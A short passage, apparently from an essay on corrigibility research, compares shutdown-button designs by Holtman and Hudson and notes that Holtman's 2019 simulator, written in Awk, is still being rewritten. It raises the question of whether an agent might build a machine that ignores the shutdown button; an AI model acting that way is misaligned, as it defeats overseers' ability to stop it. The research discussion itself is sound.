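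It makes sense to keep developing several designs while people disagree about what they want. Someone who thinks an unnecessary shutdown does little harm can reasonably prefer a design that someone worried about provocation would reject. But preferences don't determine whether Holtman's agent builds a machine that ignores the button, or whether Hudson's extension prevents such a machine. The continuing dispute over Holtman's helpers is the clearest sign that the field has not converged. Researchers could answer such questions by running each design on the same few cases. Holtman's simulator, released as open-source software in 2019, could have been a starting point for these tests, but it is written in Awk, an old text-processing language, and the commenter who defended his paper was still rewriting it in a more readable language in 2024.
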